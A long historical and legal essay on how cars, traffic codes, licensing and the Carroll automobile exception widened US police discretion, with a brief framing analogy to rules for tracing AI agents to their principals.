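# How Cars Widened Police Discretion, and Whether Rules for AI Agents Could Do the Same

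## Police, warrants and discretion before the car

Police discretion is an officer's lawful freedom to choose whether, how and against whom to enforce a rule. Officers use it when they stop one of ten speeding cars, or when they fine one driver and let the next go with a warning. American police have always had some discretion, but its reach grew greatly in the twentieth century, when most families came to own a car and nearly every driver broke traffic rules in plain view of the police.

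In *Policing the Open Road* (2019), the best-known account of that change, the legal historian Sarah Seo argues that mass car ownership made towns and states police respectable people, most of whom had seldom dealt with an officer before. These drivers constantly broke the new traffic codes. Officials wanted officers to use judgement with them, partly to avoid giving offence, and judges allowed this, especially after Carroll v. United States (1925), in which the Supreme Court let police search some cars without a warrant. Police later used the same powers mainly against racial minorities. Seo does not claim that anybody planned this. She writes in an excerpt from the book in Boston Review that the developments behind it "did not originate with an intention to do so". Other writers dispute how much of this change the car explains.

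AI agents now raise a similar problem. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If a woman tells an agent to find the cheapest train to Chicago on Friday, pay with her card and email the arrival time to her sister, she is the principal, and the railway receives an order from a program without necessarily knowing whose it is. Governments and companies are now writing rules that would let others trace agents to their principals and would keep records of what agents do. Car regulation began with similar aims, to improve safety and connect each machine to a responsible person, but it eventually gave officials powers that few of the people who wrote it had intended.

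### What a warrant does

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures and sets the conditions for warrants. It covers people and their "houses, papers, and effects", where "effects" means movable property. In 1900 it bound only federal officers, but state constitutions had similar clauses for local police.

An officer seizes a person by stopping or arresting them, and seizes a thing by taking it. A search is an official's examination of a person or private property, such as a pocket, a bedroom or a locked trunk, to find something. An officer who pulls a car over and then opens the trunk has made a seizure and then a search.

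A warrant is a judge's written permission, given in advance, for a particular search or arrest. To get one, an officer swears to facts before a judge or magistrate who has no part in the investigation. The judge decides whether those facts amount to probable cause, meaning they would lead a reasonable person to expect to find a crime or evidence of one. If they do, the judge issues a warrant naming the place to search and the person or things to seize. Someone other than the officer therefore decides whether the search should happen and sets its limits.

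Without a warrant, the officer makes that first decision alone. A judge may review it afterwards, but only if the case reaches court, which mostly happens when the search found something. According to the Boston Review excerpt, the people who challenged car searches were typically "those caught red-handed, not the wrongly suspected". A driver whom police search and send home has little reason to sue. Judges therefore mostly review searches in which they already know the officer's hunch was right.

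In 1900, an officer could arrest someone without a warrant on reasonable cause to believe that the person had committed a felony, a serious crime. For a misdemeanour, a minor crime, the officer had to see the offence take place. *The New Public* (Seo, 2016) cites an 1885 Supreme Court case for this rule. Courts had not yet adopted reasonable suspicion, the weaker standard that now justifies a brief stop but not a full search. The misdemeanour rule protected people who spent their time indoors, but it gave very little protection to a drunk man on the pavement, who committed his offence in front of the policeman. It would later give speeding drivers very little protection for the same reason.

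### Whom the police dealt with around 1900

American police forces were small, and most patrolmen walked. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of Cities Having a Population of Over 30,000* (1910) covered 158 cities in 1907 and found an average of 16 officers, detectives and patrolmen for every 10,000 inhabitants. Lincoln, Nebraska, had 4 and Atlantic City, New Jersey, had 25.1. About 94 per cent of the patrolmen on beats had neither a horse nor a bicycle, and the cities had 109 police motorcyclists in total.

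Smaller places had far fewer police. Seo said in *The Automotive Police State*, an episode of the podcast The War on Cars, that a town like Berkeley, California, had about half a dozen officers. Even a sizeable city might consider its force too small. The *Annual Report of the Police Department of the City of St. Paul* for 1898 called the department's men "entirely inadequate" for 175,000 people and fifty-five square miles. Sheriffs and constables mostly worked for the courts, serving summonses and warrants and guarding prisoners. Only five states had state police in 1905, according to Seo's essay for Cato Unbound, *From Courtesy, to Discretion… to Heightened Police Power*. Seo's description of the police of the time as "few in number" fits the countryside and small towns better than Washington, which had 23.4 officers per 10,000 people in 1907.

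Private citizens once did much of what police and prosecutors do now. In a private prosecution, the victim of a theft or a beating started the case by making an accusation to a court official. Banks and wealthy families hired their own patrols and detectives. Accounts differ on how long private prosecution lasted. In a Cato Unbound essay, Seo writes that citizens usually brought the charges until the early twentieth century. Steinberg (1984), in *From Private Prosecution to Plea Bargaining*, places the system's dominance in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The legal scholar Emma Kaufman, whose research NYU Law's *Going Private* describes, found it widespread until the late nineteenth century. Public prosecutors had probably taken over in many big cities by 1900, so Seo's date fits private detectives and patrols better than private charges.

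Arrest figures give a fair idea of how the police themselves spent their time. The blog Stuff Nobody Cares About, in *You’re Under Arrest*, lists the main entries in the New York police department's report for 1905:

| Offence, New York City, 1905 | Arrests |
|---|---|
| Drunkenness, alone or with disorderly conduct | 52,316 |
| Disorderly conduct | 39,972 |
| Vagrancy | 8,333 |
| "Suspicious person" | 7,991 |
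| Burglary | 2,279 |
| Murder | 16 |
| All offences | 198,356 |

The Census Bureau printed the same number for drunkenness. It also cautioned that a city's arrest total reflected local laws and "the activity of the police department" more than it served as "a criterion of morals". The figures therefore recorded whom the police had chosen to arrest. The 7,991 "suspicious persons" are an example, since the charge describes an officer's opinion of a person more than anything the person did.

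Vagrancy, the offence of having no settled home or regular work, worked in much the same way. The Denver Public Library's guide to the city's police court records for 1895 to 1904 describes penalties as high as a $300 fine or 90 days in jail. Usually the vagrant instead accepted the court's offer to leave the city within 24 hours and stay away. Others worked in chain gangs or the city stables.

Police already had wide discretion over some people before the car, and they closely watched Black Americans, immigrants and the poor. Immigrants made up more than half of the people New York police arrested in 1905 and just under half of the city's residents. Some of that small gap must come from age, because immigrants were more often adults. Black New Yorkers made up about 2 per cent of the population and about 5 per cent of the arrests, a gap that is harder to explain. Labourers were the largest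 occupational group among those arrested. In the South, states had passed vagrancy laws after the Civil War that let officers arrest Black people who could not show that they had an employer, and local officials hired out many of the convicted as forced labour.

In the Cato Unbound essay, Seo accepts that police discretion existed in practice before the car but received little scrutiny. One likely reason is that the people subject to it seldom had the money or social standing to take an officer to court. Middle-class Americans had both, but they had little occasion to challenge the police until they began to drive.

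### The shooting of Mary Bates

An Arizona case from the early years of mass-produced cars shows how a court treated officers who tried to stop respectable people on the road. Around midnight on 11 April 1916, the sheriff's office in Tucson got a telephone call from Pastime Park, a pleasure resort north of the city, where someone had beaten a woman and robbed her of jewellery worth $2,000. The sheriff sent two deputies, Thomas Johns and Joseph Wiley, in a hired car with a driver, and a city policeman, Ramon Salazar, joined them.

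A few minutes later they came up behind Captain John Bates and his wife Mary, who were driving home from a friend's house at about 25 miles an hour. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Wiley v. State* (1918) sets out conflicting accounts of what happened next. The officers testified that the car had been coming towards them and suddenly turned round, though their own driver had seen no car coming towards him. They said they shouted "stop" and that they were officers, and fired only when the car kept going. Bates testified that he never turned. He said he heard a bang, took it for a burst tyre and braked, and then his wife said, "I am shot." He also said the officers searched the boxes at the back of his car and told him they had instructions to look for alcohol. The officers denied it.

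There were four shots. Johns fired the first two, and the first killed Mary Bates.

A jury convicted all three men of second-degree murder. On appeal, in February 1918, the Arizona Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Johns and ordered the dismissal of the charges against Wiley and Salazar. (Seo, speaking to The War on Cars, dates the decision to 1916. That was the year of the shooting and of an earlier ruling, the Arizona Supreme Court's *Wiley v. State* (1916), which only settled that Wiley could have bail.)

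The 1918 decision rested on the officers' lack of reasonable cause, not their lack of a warrant. Arizona law let an officer make an arrest at night without a warrant if he had reasonable cause to believe that the person had committed a felony, and the judges accepted that the officers were doing their duty when they set out for the park. But the telephone caller had not described the robber or said whether he had fled. The officers had only the Bateses' supposed turn in the road and failure to stop, and with both cars' mufflers wide open they should have realised that nobody could hear them shouting.

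The court added that even if the couple had heard and driven on, it would have been wrong to infer guilt, because the scene was "more suggestive of a holdup by highwaymen than an arrest by peace officers". Because the Bateses had committed no crime, they were "entitled to proceed on their way without interruption or molestation".

The murder conviction then followed from ordinary criminal law. Stopping innocent people by gunfire was false imprisonment by violence, a felony in Arizona, and a person who killed while committing a felony was guilty of murder even without meaning to kill. Wiley and Salazar were not held responsible because Johns's first shot killed the victim before either of them had fired, and the three had not planned to shoot. The judges also worried that if each member of a posse answered for every other member, it would be "extremely unsafe" for officers to pursue suspects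 together.

Seo reads the ruling broadly, as giving drivers the right to judge for themselves whether an officer had legal cause to stop them, and to drive on if they thought not. This goes a little beyond the text, because the judges also wrote that the effort to stop the car "did not become unlawful until the appellants began shooting at it". Officers could shout at any car, but they needed good cause to force it to stop. Seo is right, though, that this is far from modern law, under which a driver who ignores a police signal commits an offence.

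The verdict is weak evidence of how courts generally treated victims of the police. The Bateses were white, wealthy and well connected, and an Arizona jury might have treated the death of a Mexican labourer differently. The judges complained that too many officers believed they held "the power of life and death", which suggests that officers used more force in practice than the law allowed.

Similar shootings happened elsewhere. Seo told The War on Cars of about half a dozen such cases, and in 1922 the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals heard a case about a posse that had fired into an unidentified car. Part of the cause was that drivers could not recognise a police car. As late as 1934, according to the Boston Review excerpt, a consultant urged the Dallas police to paint their cars red, yellow or aluminium, because a frightened driver might flee from officers he took for robbers. Officers,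 in turn, could not easily tell who was in the car ahead at night on a rough road. The Tucson men said they had fired to "find out who the parties were in the car".

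## Traffic codes, number plates and driver licences, 1900–1940

The Tucson officers might have learned who was in the car without shooting at it. Arizona already registered motor vehicles in 1916, so if they could read the number on the back of the car in the dark, it should have led them to Captain Bates the next morning. Between 1900 and 1940 the states built up a system of number plates, driver licences, speed limits and equipment rules to control cars. Legislators wanted fewer deaths and more money for roads.

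### Cars and road deaths

Before cars, people in the street mostly sorted out traffic among themselves. Liberal Currents' *Driving, Police Power, and the Word*, a review of Seo's book, describes nineteenth-century traffic laws as a matter for private lawsuits. After a collision, one side would argue that the other had broken a rule and was therefore careless. This worked well enough when horses trotted at five to ten miles an hour. Cars could average thirty to fifty miles an hour, as Seo notes in *The New Public*, and many early drivers crashed because they did not slow down for corners. According to Pearl (2020), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, angry crowds in New York attacked cars at least thirteen times in 1904, and the city sent police to protect motorists on several streets.

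The figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) give the scale of the change:

| Year | Registered vehicles | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 0.1 | 36 | 36.0 |
| 1910 | 468,500 | 3.6 | 1,599 | 44.7 |
| 1920 | 9,239,161 | 47.6 | 12,155 | 25.5 |
| 1930 | 26,749,853 | 206.3 | 31,204 | 15.1 |
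| 1940 | 32,453,233 | 302.2 | 32,914 | 10.9 |

Between 1910 and 1930, traffic deaths rose almost twentyfold, but miles driven rose almost sixtyfold, so deaths per mile fell sharply. The earliest mileage figures are rough. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody was estimating mileage yet in 1913, so those figures must be later reconstructions.

Most people at the time looked at total deaths rather than deaths per mile. The risk to an ordinary person, driver or not, kept rising until 1937, when 30.8 of every 100,000 Americans died in motor accidents. In Berkeley, California, traffic caused 10 of the town's 21 accidental deaths and 267 of its 330 accidental injuries in 1923. By 1930 more than four times as many Americans died in car accidents as from crime. August Vollmer, Berkeley's police chief and a leader of the movement to make policing a profession,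 wrote that this statistic "might be startling" if it were not so familiar.

### Number plates

On 25 April 1901, New York became the first state to require identifying marks on cars (Fabry 2016, *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates*). Owners had to register with the state and put their initials on the back of the car in letters at least three inches high. The state didn't supply the letters, so some owners used metal house letters on leather or wood and others painted them on the car. Too many owners had the same initials, so in May 1903 the legislature told the secretary of state to give each owner a number. Massachusetts began issuing its own plates that year. Connecticut had also passed a motor vehicle law in 1901, which Pearl calls the country's first.

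The New York *Tribune* described motorists as "rejoicing" over the 1901 law, because it stopped much of the harassment they had faced from towns' local rules. Towns could no longer ban cars from their roads, or set speed limits below 8 miles an hour in cities and 15 in the country. Drivers gave up some anonymity and got access to every street in the state. In 1907 the American Automobile Association and the car industry lobbied Congress for a single federal law on registration and licences, which they hoped would override the many state ones. They failed, but by 1915 nearly every state registered vehicles, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Year in Which Motor Vehicles Were First Registered* (1997).

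Early number plates gave the police little new power. A witness could report the number of a car that had run someone down, and an official could look up the owner in the state's records, one car at a time. Cameras and databases that could track a car's movements by its plate came much later.

### Driver licences

A plate identified a car's owner, who might not be the person driving it. Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first driver licence laws in 1903, and Rhode Island was the first state to require an examination, in 1908, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver License Administration Requirements and Fees* (1992). Most states took much longer. The dates in the Federal Highway Administration's *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) give these totals for the 48 states of the time:

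| By the end of | States with a licence law | States with an examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 10 | 2 |
| 1920 | 14 | 6 |
| 1930 | 22 | 13 |
| 1940 | 44 | 33 |

Some of these dates are inexact. The federal table gives 1913 for New Jersey, for example, but the state's statute in force in 1908 already required an examination. Still, for decades many states licensed people without finding out whether they could drive, and Missouri did so for 49 years. Such a licence brought in a fee and gave the state a name and a record it could cancel, but it did little to keep bad drivers off the road. In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, complained that a first-time driver had mistaken the accelerator for the brake and run down one of his friends on the pavement.

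Driver licences cannot explain most of the early improvement in road safety. Deaths per mile fell by more than 40 per cent between 1910 and 1920, when only 14 states had a licence law and 6 required an examination. In 1954 South Dakota became the last state to require a licence, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Licensing* dates universal examinations to 1959.

### Speed limits, equipment and a model code

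States and towns also made rules for driving itself. They required lamps and brakes, decided who had the right of way among cars, horses, carriages and pedestrians, and regulated the angle at which drivers should turn from one street into another. Pedestrians had to follow rules too, and Americans began to speak of "jaywalking".

Many of the rules were hard to follow. California's Motor Vehicle Act of 1915 banned driving faster than was "reasonable and proper", and another section listed circumstances in which 10, 15, 20, 30 or 35 miles an hour was too fast. Few roads had signs, so drivers had to remember the list and guess which limit applied. Vollmer blamed legislators who rushed out new rules after each bad accident. When California passed a longer act in 1919, police chiefs agreed to make no arrests for sixty days except for "deliberate violations". They did not say how officers should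 recognise one. The chiefs had suspended most of a state law on their own authority, apparently without much controversy.

Traffic rules also changed at every state line. Hoover called a national conference in Washington on 15 and 16 December 1924, and more than 900 people attended, including police officials, car manufacturers, insurers and civic groups, according to Transportation History's *1924* (2021). The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924) reported 22,600 deaths in street and highway accidents in 1923, about 85 per cent of them involving cars. Hoover told the delegates that a man who carefully followed the traffic rules of either Washington or New York could be "arrested and convicted on a dozen counts" on the road between the two cities. He blamed the accidents mainly on a reckless or incompetent minority of drivers and wanted much harsher punishment for them.

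The delegates called for "uniform, impartial enforcement" by adequate police. According to Seo in Cato Unbound, they also recommended that states make it a misdemeanour to disobey any traffic officer's order or direction. Only six years earlier, the Arizona Supreme Court had held that the Bateses were entitled to drive on.

President Coolidge told the conference that traffic was a matter for the states, so the delegates could only offer them a model to copy. A committee published a draft in January 1926, in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926), under the name Uniform Vehicle Code. It contained three model acts:

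- The first required owners to register every motor vehicle, display plates and hold a certificate of title, which is a document proving ownership. A state motor vehicle department would keep the records.
- The second required every driver to hold a licence and pass an examination, though the department could waive the examination for people who had already driven satisfactorily for a year. The minimum age was sixteen.
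- The third set the rules of the road and the required equipment, from brakes and horns to mirrors and lamps.

The speed rule in the third act gave the police considerable discretion. It presumed that 15 miles an hour was lawful in congested districts, 20 in residential ones and 35 in open country. But a driver also had to drive at a speed that was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions, so someone going 14 miles an hour in town could still be breaking the law if an officer thought the street too crowded or the surface too wet. The licensing act gave even broader discretion, since the department could suspend a licence for any reason that it "deems sufficient", although the driver could then go to court.

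The code also made garage owners help keep watch by requiring them to report any damaged car to the authorities within 24 hours, whether or not they suspected a crime. The aim was presumably to catch drivers who had fled an accident.

The committee that wrote this code had 34 members, mostly lawyers, insurers, state officials and people from car clubs and transport companies. Only two ran police forces, the police chief of Grand Rapids and the police commissioner of Baltimore. This fits Seo's view that nobody designed the rules to widen police power. The committee wanted a driver from Ohio to know what to do in Pennsylvania.

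### Hendrick, Kane and the privilege of driving

A Maryland law that took effect on 1 July 1910 required owners to register their cars, for between six and eighteen dollars a year depending on horsepower, and drivers to buy a two-dollar licence. On 27 July John Hendrick drove from his office in Washington into Prince George's County, Maryland, without a registration certificate. Officers arrested him, and a justice of the peace fined him fifteen dollars.

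Hendrick appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided *Hendrick v. Maryland* in 1915. His lawyers argued that the law interfered with commerce between states, blocked citizens from passing through Maryland, and was really a tax. They also objected that Maryland gave visitors from other states two free weeks a year but denied this to people from the District of Columbia. The justices rejected the last complaint because Hendrick had not shown that he had followed the District's own rules or asked Maryland for a visitor's tag.

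On the main question, the justices relied on the police power, which is a state's general power to make laws for health, safety and order and has no special connection with police officers. They reasoned that because cars were dangerous and wore out the roads, Maryland could register them, license their drivers and charge both for using roads it had built at great cost. They had already let Alabama examine and license railway engineers, and they reasoned that a state could test car drivers too. The comparison is fair as far as public safety goes, but few people drove trains for a living, while driving a car would soon be part of ordinary life.

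The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kane v. New Jersey* (1916) went a little further. Kane, who lived in New York, was driving through New Jersey to Pennsylvania. He held driver licences from both New York and New Jersey, but he had registered his car only in New York. He also had not signed a form naming New Jersey's secretary of state as his agent, which would have let anyone he injured there sue him by delivering the papers to that official. A court fined him five dollars. His lawyers argued that using the streets was "a natural right of every citizen" that a legislature could not turn into a privilege.

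Justice Louis Brandeis upheld the fine without taking up that argument. He wrote that enforceable penalties helped make people obey the law, and that the speed of cars made enforcement a real problem with drivers from elsewhere. New Jersey could collect more in fees than its motor vehicle department cost, because the surplus went to road repairs. In 1927, in *Hess v. Pawloski*, the U.S. Supreme Court also approved a Massachusetts law that did away with the form. Visitors accepted the state's registrar as their agent for lawsuits over accidents simply by driving there.

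State courts called driving a privilege, though the justices had not needed to. Seo quotes a judgment which held that operating a car on a public road was "not a natural or unrestrained right, but a privilege" open to reasonable regulation. Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, cited the passage in the 1960s as an example of how much power the state gained by handing out things that people needed. The state normally has to justify each limit on a right and give people a fair hearing before taking it away, but it can attach conditions to a privilege and withdraw it when someone breaks them.

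Some of those conditions concerned safety. New York required drivers whom police reasonably suspected of drunk driving to take a sobriety test or lose their licences, and a court upheld the law although it pressed drivers to give evidence against themselves. In New Jersey, an official could suspend a licence even after a court had acquitted the driver. Other conditions had little to do with driving. New York took away the licence of anyone convicted under the Smith Act, a federal law against advocating the overthrow of the government. The practice of acting before a trial lasted, and by 1992, 29 states had laws for suspending licences after a drunk-driving arrest, before the case reached court.

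Calling driving a "privilege" probably mattered less for the basic system than critics suggest, because the police power alone was enough to justify plates, tests and speed limits. The label did harm where the state used it to demand something it could not easily have required otherwise, and the harm grew as people came to depend on cars. Losing a licence in 1910 annoyed a rich man with a hobby, but by the 1950s it could put a commuter out of work.

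### When nearly every driver breaks a rule

By the 1920s traffic rules were so numerous and vague that hardly anyone could obey them all. Vollmer thought that few people could drive "without violating one or many of them every hour of the day". This was an experienced policeman's impression rather than a count, but Hoover, who was also describing ordinary drivers, made a similar point in his remark about the road to New York.

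A simple formula shows what this does to enforcement. A driver's chance of being stopped on a given day is roughly

chance of a stop = *o* × *v* × *s*

where *o* is the chance that an officer sees the driver, *v* is the chance that the driver breaks a rule while the officer is watching, and *s* is the chance that the officer decides to stop a driver whom he has seen breaking a rule. When few people break the rules, *v* varies a lot from one driver to another, and a careful driver can bring it close to zero. When nearly everyone breaks them, *v* is close to 1 for everybody. It then tells us almost nothing about who will be stopped, and the outcome depends on *o* and *s*. Police commanders largely control *o* when they decide where to post officers, and the officer on the road controls *s*.

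Suppose 500 cars pass an officer during a shift and he has time to stop 10. If 2 per cent of the drivers break a rule, he can stop all 10 offenders, and the other 490 drivers have no reason to expect a stop. If 90 per cent break a rule, he has to let 440 of the 450 offenders go. If he chose at random, each offender would have about a 2 per cent chance of being stopped.

The officer need not choose at random which offenders to stop. Suppose 50 of the 500 cars are old and shabby, and their drivers break the rules as often as everyone else, so that 45 of them commit an offence, as do 405 drivers of better cars. The officer distrusts shabby cars and makes 8 of his 10 stops among them. An offender in a shabby car has about an 18 per cent chance of being stopped, and an offender in a better car has about half of one per cent. The offender in the shabby car is therefore 36 times as likely to be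 stopped for the same driving. Each stop is lawful because the driver did break a rule, and the officer's record for the day shows only ten valid offences.

The formula leaves out how serious an offence is. Many officers would go after the fastest car first, and a department could order them to ignore anyone less than ten miles an hour over the limit. Either practice makes *v* matter again, since it shrinks the group of drivers worth stopping. But the traffic code set no such rule, so it had to come from the department or the officer. Decades later, police used this freedom to stop drivers for minor offences while looking for something else.

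### Bigger forces and polite officers

It was not obvious that the police should do this work. Many chiefs told Vollmer's generation that traffic was "a separate and distinct type of service". Vollmer wanted a separate agency for it, and pointed out that the federal government already had postal inspectors and Treasury agents, each with a narrow job. Maryland tried something similar with a 1914 law, held in the Maryland State Archives, that required the commissioner of motor vehicles to employ deputies on motorcycles to enforce traffic law across the state, so the office that issued licences had its own patrol.

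Some places tried to manage without more officers. *License and Registration, Please*, another review of Seo's book, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes education campaigns and "vigilance committees" of residents who reported bad drivers, but deaths kept rising. Vollmer doubted that politicians would pay for a new traffic agency and expected the police to get the job anyway, which they did. Giving traffic enforcement to the police may have been the most important choice in this history, though it was made largely to save money. A policeman who also handles burglary has a reason to wonder what is in the boot of a car he stops, unlike an inspector who only gives out traffic tickets.

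New York, Minneapolis and Los Angeles all hired more officers to handle the new traffic work, and arrests for traffic offences rose sharply. State policing changed more, growing from five forces in 1905 to nearly 48 by the end of the 1930s. In Seo's account, the new state forces existed mainly to enforce traffic law. Patrolmen soon found that they could look for stolen cars and illegal alcohol at the same time.

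Seo argues that traffic explains the growth of police forces better than rising crime does. Criminals with cars crossed city and county lines, and local councils did not want to pay for chasing people who might not be their responsibility. Insurance companies did much of the work against car theft. But traffic was a daily nuisance on every council's own streets. The argument is good for towns but less certain for the states, because Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that began in 1920, gave officials another reason to want highway patrols in the same period. Seo accepts that nobody can measure exactly how much of the growth came from traffic, but calls traffic a "dominant factor".

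Early motorists were mostly well-to-do, and after 1926 more than half of American families owned a car. The new officers were therefore stopping doctors, shopkeepers and their wives. Police chiefs worried about how these drivers would react, so they trained their men to be polite. South Dakota called its highway patrol the Courtesy Patrol until 1937, and Colorado kept the name Highway Courtesy Patrol until 1945. San Francisco, like many cities, wrote courtesy into its municipal code.

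Drivers could resent a fine even from a polite officer, so training manuals told officers to use their judgement about whether to enforce the law at all. An officer who saw a violation could ignore it, give a warning, write a citation or make an arrest. One expert insisted that officers "cannot and should not" handle all violators in exactly the same manner. Consultants advised officers to pick the mildest option, or do nothing, when anything more might turn a respectable driver against the police.

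The advice made some sense, because drivers broke the rules constantly, usually without harm, and a police force that punished every violation would have overwhelmed the courts and made itself hated. But the advice was the opposite of the "uniform, impartial enforcement" that the delegates in Washington had called for in 1924. Discretion was now official policy, and the courts that later judged stops and searches would be dealing with officers who had been trained to treat drivers differently from one another.

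Leniency also required officers to decide who deserved it. In 1932, after receiving numerous complaints about the police, the Los Angeles County grand jury, a panel of prominent citizens, recommended that officers be courteous to "the average citizen". It did not want the same courtesy for "dangerous and known criminals". Seo argues that the people who wrote such advice pictured the average citizen as white and middle-class. Officers could tell little from the car, because rich and poor, honest and dishonest, increasingly drove the same mass-produced models, so they had to walk up to the window and judge the person inside.

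## The car exception to the search warrant, 1925–2018

In the early 1920s, it was unclear whether police needed a warrant to search a car. Rulings in Mississippi, Minnesota and Wisconsin had gone against warrantless car searches, one in Ohio had supported them, and the Supreme Court had never decided the question. In March 1925 the Court created the car exception (lawyers say "automobile exception"), which lets police search a vehicle without a warrant if they have probable cause. The justices first justified the rule on the ground that a car can drive away. Sixty years later they were also citing the state's close regulation of cars.

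### The whiskey in the seat

The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carroll et al. v. United States* (1925). On 29 September 1921, Fred Cronenwett, who was in charge of federal Prohibition enforcement around Grand Rapids, Michigan, sat in a colleague's apartment, posing as a Mr Stafford from a chair company. Three men, including George Carroll and John Kiro, came and agreed to sell him three cases of whiskey at about $130 each. They left to fetch it, but one returned to say that their supplier was out and that they would deliver it the next day. They never delivered it, and Chief Justice William Howard Taft, who wrote the Court's opinion, guessed that they had become suspicious.

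The agents did learn the number of the men's car, an Oldsmobile roadster. On 6 October Cronenwett saw it heading for Detroit, which lies across the river from Canada and was one of the main entry points for smuggled liquor. He followed it about halfway there before losing it. On 15 December he was on an ordinary patrol with other officers when Carroll and Kiro passed in the same car, coming from the direction of Detroit. Nobody had told him to expect them. The officers turned round and caught up with the car sixteen miles outside Grand Rapids, where Cronenwett stepped out on to his running board and told Carroll to stop.

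Carroll greeted Cronenwett as "Fred". Cronenwett looked in the rear compartment and under the seat cushion and found nothing. Then he hit the back of the seat with his fist, noticed it was "practically solid" and tore it open. Someone had replaced the stuffing with 68 bottles of whiskey and gin. Carroll asked for one more chance, promised to make it right and pulled out some banknotes, including a ten-dollar bill.

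A federal court convicted both men after prosecutors put two of the bottles in evidence. On appeal, their lawyers had a good argument. A first offence of transporting liquor was only a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $500, so Cronenwett had to see it happen before he could make an arrest, and he could not see whiskey hidden in the upholstery. The lawyers argued that without a lawful arrest there could be no lawful search, and that finding the bottles could not make the search lawful afterwards. Otherwise, they said, police could search every car and pedestrian on the highway and justify any search that found something.

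### Taft's argument

Taft began with the wording of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids only unreasonable searches, and asked what people had thought unreasonable when they adopted it. In 1789 the same Congress that proposed the amendment let customs officers search a ship if they had reason to suspect smuggled goods, but made them get a warrant to search a house. An 1815 law extended the power to vehicles on land. Taft thought the difference was practical. A house stays where it is while an officer gets a warrant, but a ship or a wagon may leave the judge's territory first, and a car could leave faster than either.

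Taft found the same distinction in the Prohibition laws. In 1921 the Senate had voted to make it a crime for a federal officer to search anyone's property without a warrant. A House committee objected that it was "impossible to get a warrant to stop an automobile" and that officers without this power "might as well be discharged". The final act made it a crime to search a private home without a warrant, while an officer who searched other property without one committed a crime only if he acted maliciously and without reasonable cause. Taft took this as proof that Congress meant to let officers search cars without a warrant.

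The remaining issue was the misdemeanour rule. Taft wrote that the Prohibition law aimed mainly to destroy the liquor and only secondarily to punish the driver. The search therefore depended on whether Cronenwett had reasonable cause to believe that the car contained liquor, not on any right to arrest Carroll.

Taft set two limits. He wrote that it would be "intolerable and unreasonable" to let agents stop every car on the chance of finding liquor, because people lawfully using the highways had a right to pass unless an officer had probable cause. He also required officers to get a warrant whenever they reasonably could, but later judges gradually gave up that rule while keeping the probable cause requirement.

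Taft's reasoning fits the roadster stop well. Cronenwett had known about the two men for eleven weeks, but he could not have told a judge when their car would be carrying whiskey. When he met it on the road, he could search it, let it go, or hold it and leave the men stranded on a December day while somebody drove to Grand Rapids for a warrant.

It is less clear whether he had probable cause. Justice James McReynolds, dissenting with Justice George Sutherland, pointed out that the only suspicious event was a conversation about whiskey that nobody had delivered. He asked whether such a conversation allowed officers to arrest a man "whenever thereafter he ventures to drive an automobile on the road to Detroit." He also thought the majority had misread the statute, which told officers to act when they "discover" someone transporting liquor. "To discover and to suspect are wholly different things,"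 he wrote. An Oxford University Press textbook notes that the two dissenters were the most conservative justices on the Court.

The case was close on its facts. Cronenwett knew much more about Carroll than the Tucson deputies had known about Captain Bates. He knew the men had offered to sell whiskey, had come to do so in this car, and were now driving it back from a place that supplied whiskey. But no one asked a judge, and a judge who heard the same facts on the morning of 15 December might well have wanted evidence more recent than September.

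*Carroll* mainly changed who first decided whether a car could be searched. Police still needed probable cause, but the officer on the road now made that decision himself, in seconds, without swearing to anything or writing it down. If he was wrong, the owner could sue him for damages and have the evidence excluded from court, but these remedies did little for an innocent driver whose seat had been torn open.

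The agents were enforcing Prohibition, which some historians credit with much of the growth in police power that Seo attributes to cars. But Taft's main argument was not specific to alcohol, and after Prohibition ended in 1933 police used the exception to search for stolen goods, guns and drugs.

### A bag of heroin in five places

Suppose a reliable informant tells the police that he has just watched a man put heroin into a brown paper bag, and gives them the man's name and address. Their probable cause to search the bag is equally strong wherever the man takes it, but whether they need a warrant depends on where that is.

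If the man keeps the bag in his kitchen, police need a warrant to get it, unless he agrees to the search or there is an emergency. If he carries it down the street, they may take it from him, but under *United States v. Chadwick* (1977) they normally need a warrant to open it. That requirement protects him less than it seems to, because police have grounds to arrest him and may often search what a person is carrying when they make an arrest. If he drives off with the bag in his boot, *Carroll* lets them stop the car and search it. It took the Supreme Court until 1991 to settle whether they could also open the bag. He could also keep the bag in a motor home, or in a car beside his house.

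### A car at the police station

Taft's argument assumed that the car might get away, but four decades later police in Pennsylvania searched a car that no longer could. On the night of 20 May 1963, two armed men robbed a petrol station in North Braddock and made the attendant put the coins into his own glove. Two teenagers had noticed a blue station wagon circling the block with four men in it, one wearing a green sweater. Within an hour police stopped a matching car two miles away, arrested the four men inside and drove the car to the police station. They searched it there and found two revolvers and a glove full of small change in a compartment under the dashboard. Frank Chambers, who was wearing the green sweater, went to prison.

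In *Chambers v. Maroney* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless car search even though police had the car and the four men in custody and could have gone to a judge without any risk of losing the guns. The police could have lawfully searched the car when they stopped it, and the Court saw no constitutional difference between searching a car immediately without a warrant and holding it until a judge decided whether to issue one. In *California v. Acevedo* (1991), the Court described this as a refinement of the urgency requirement. In effect, judges were to ask whether the search had been urgent when police seized the car, even if it no longer was when they searched it.

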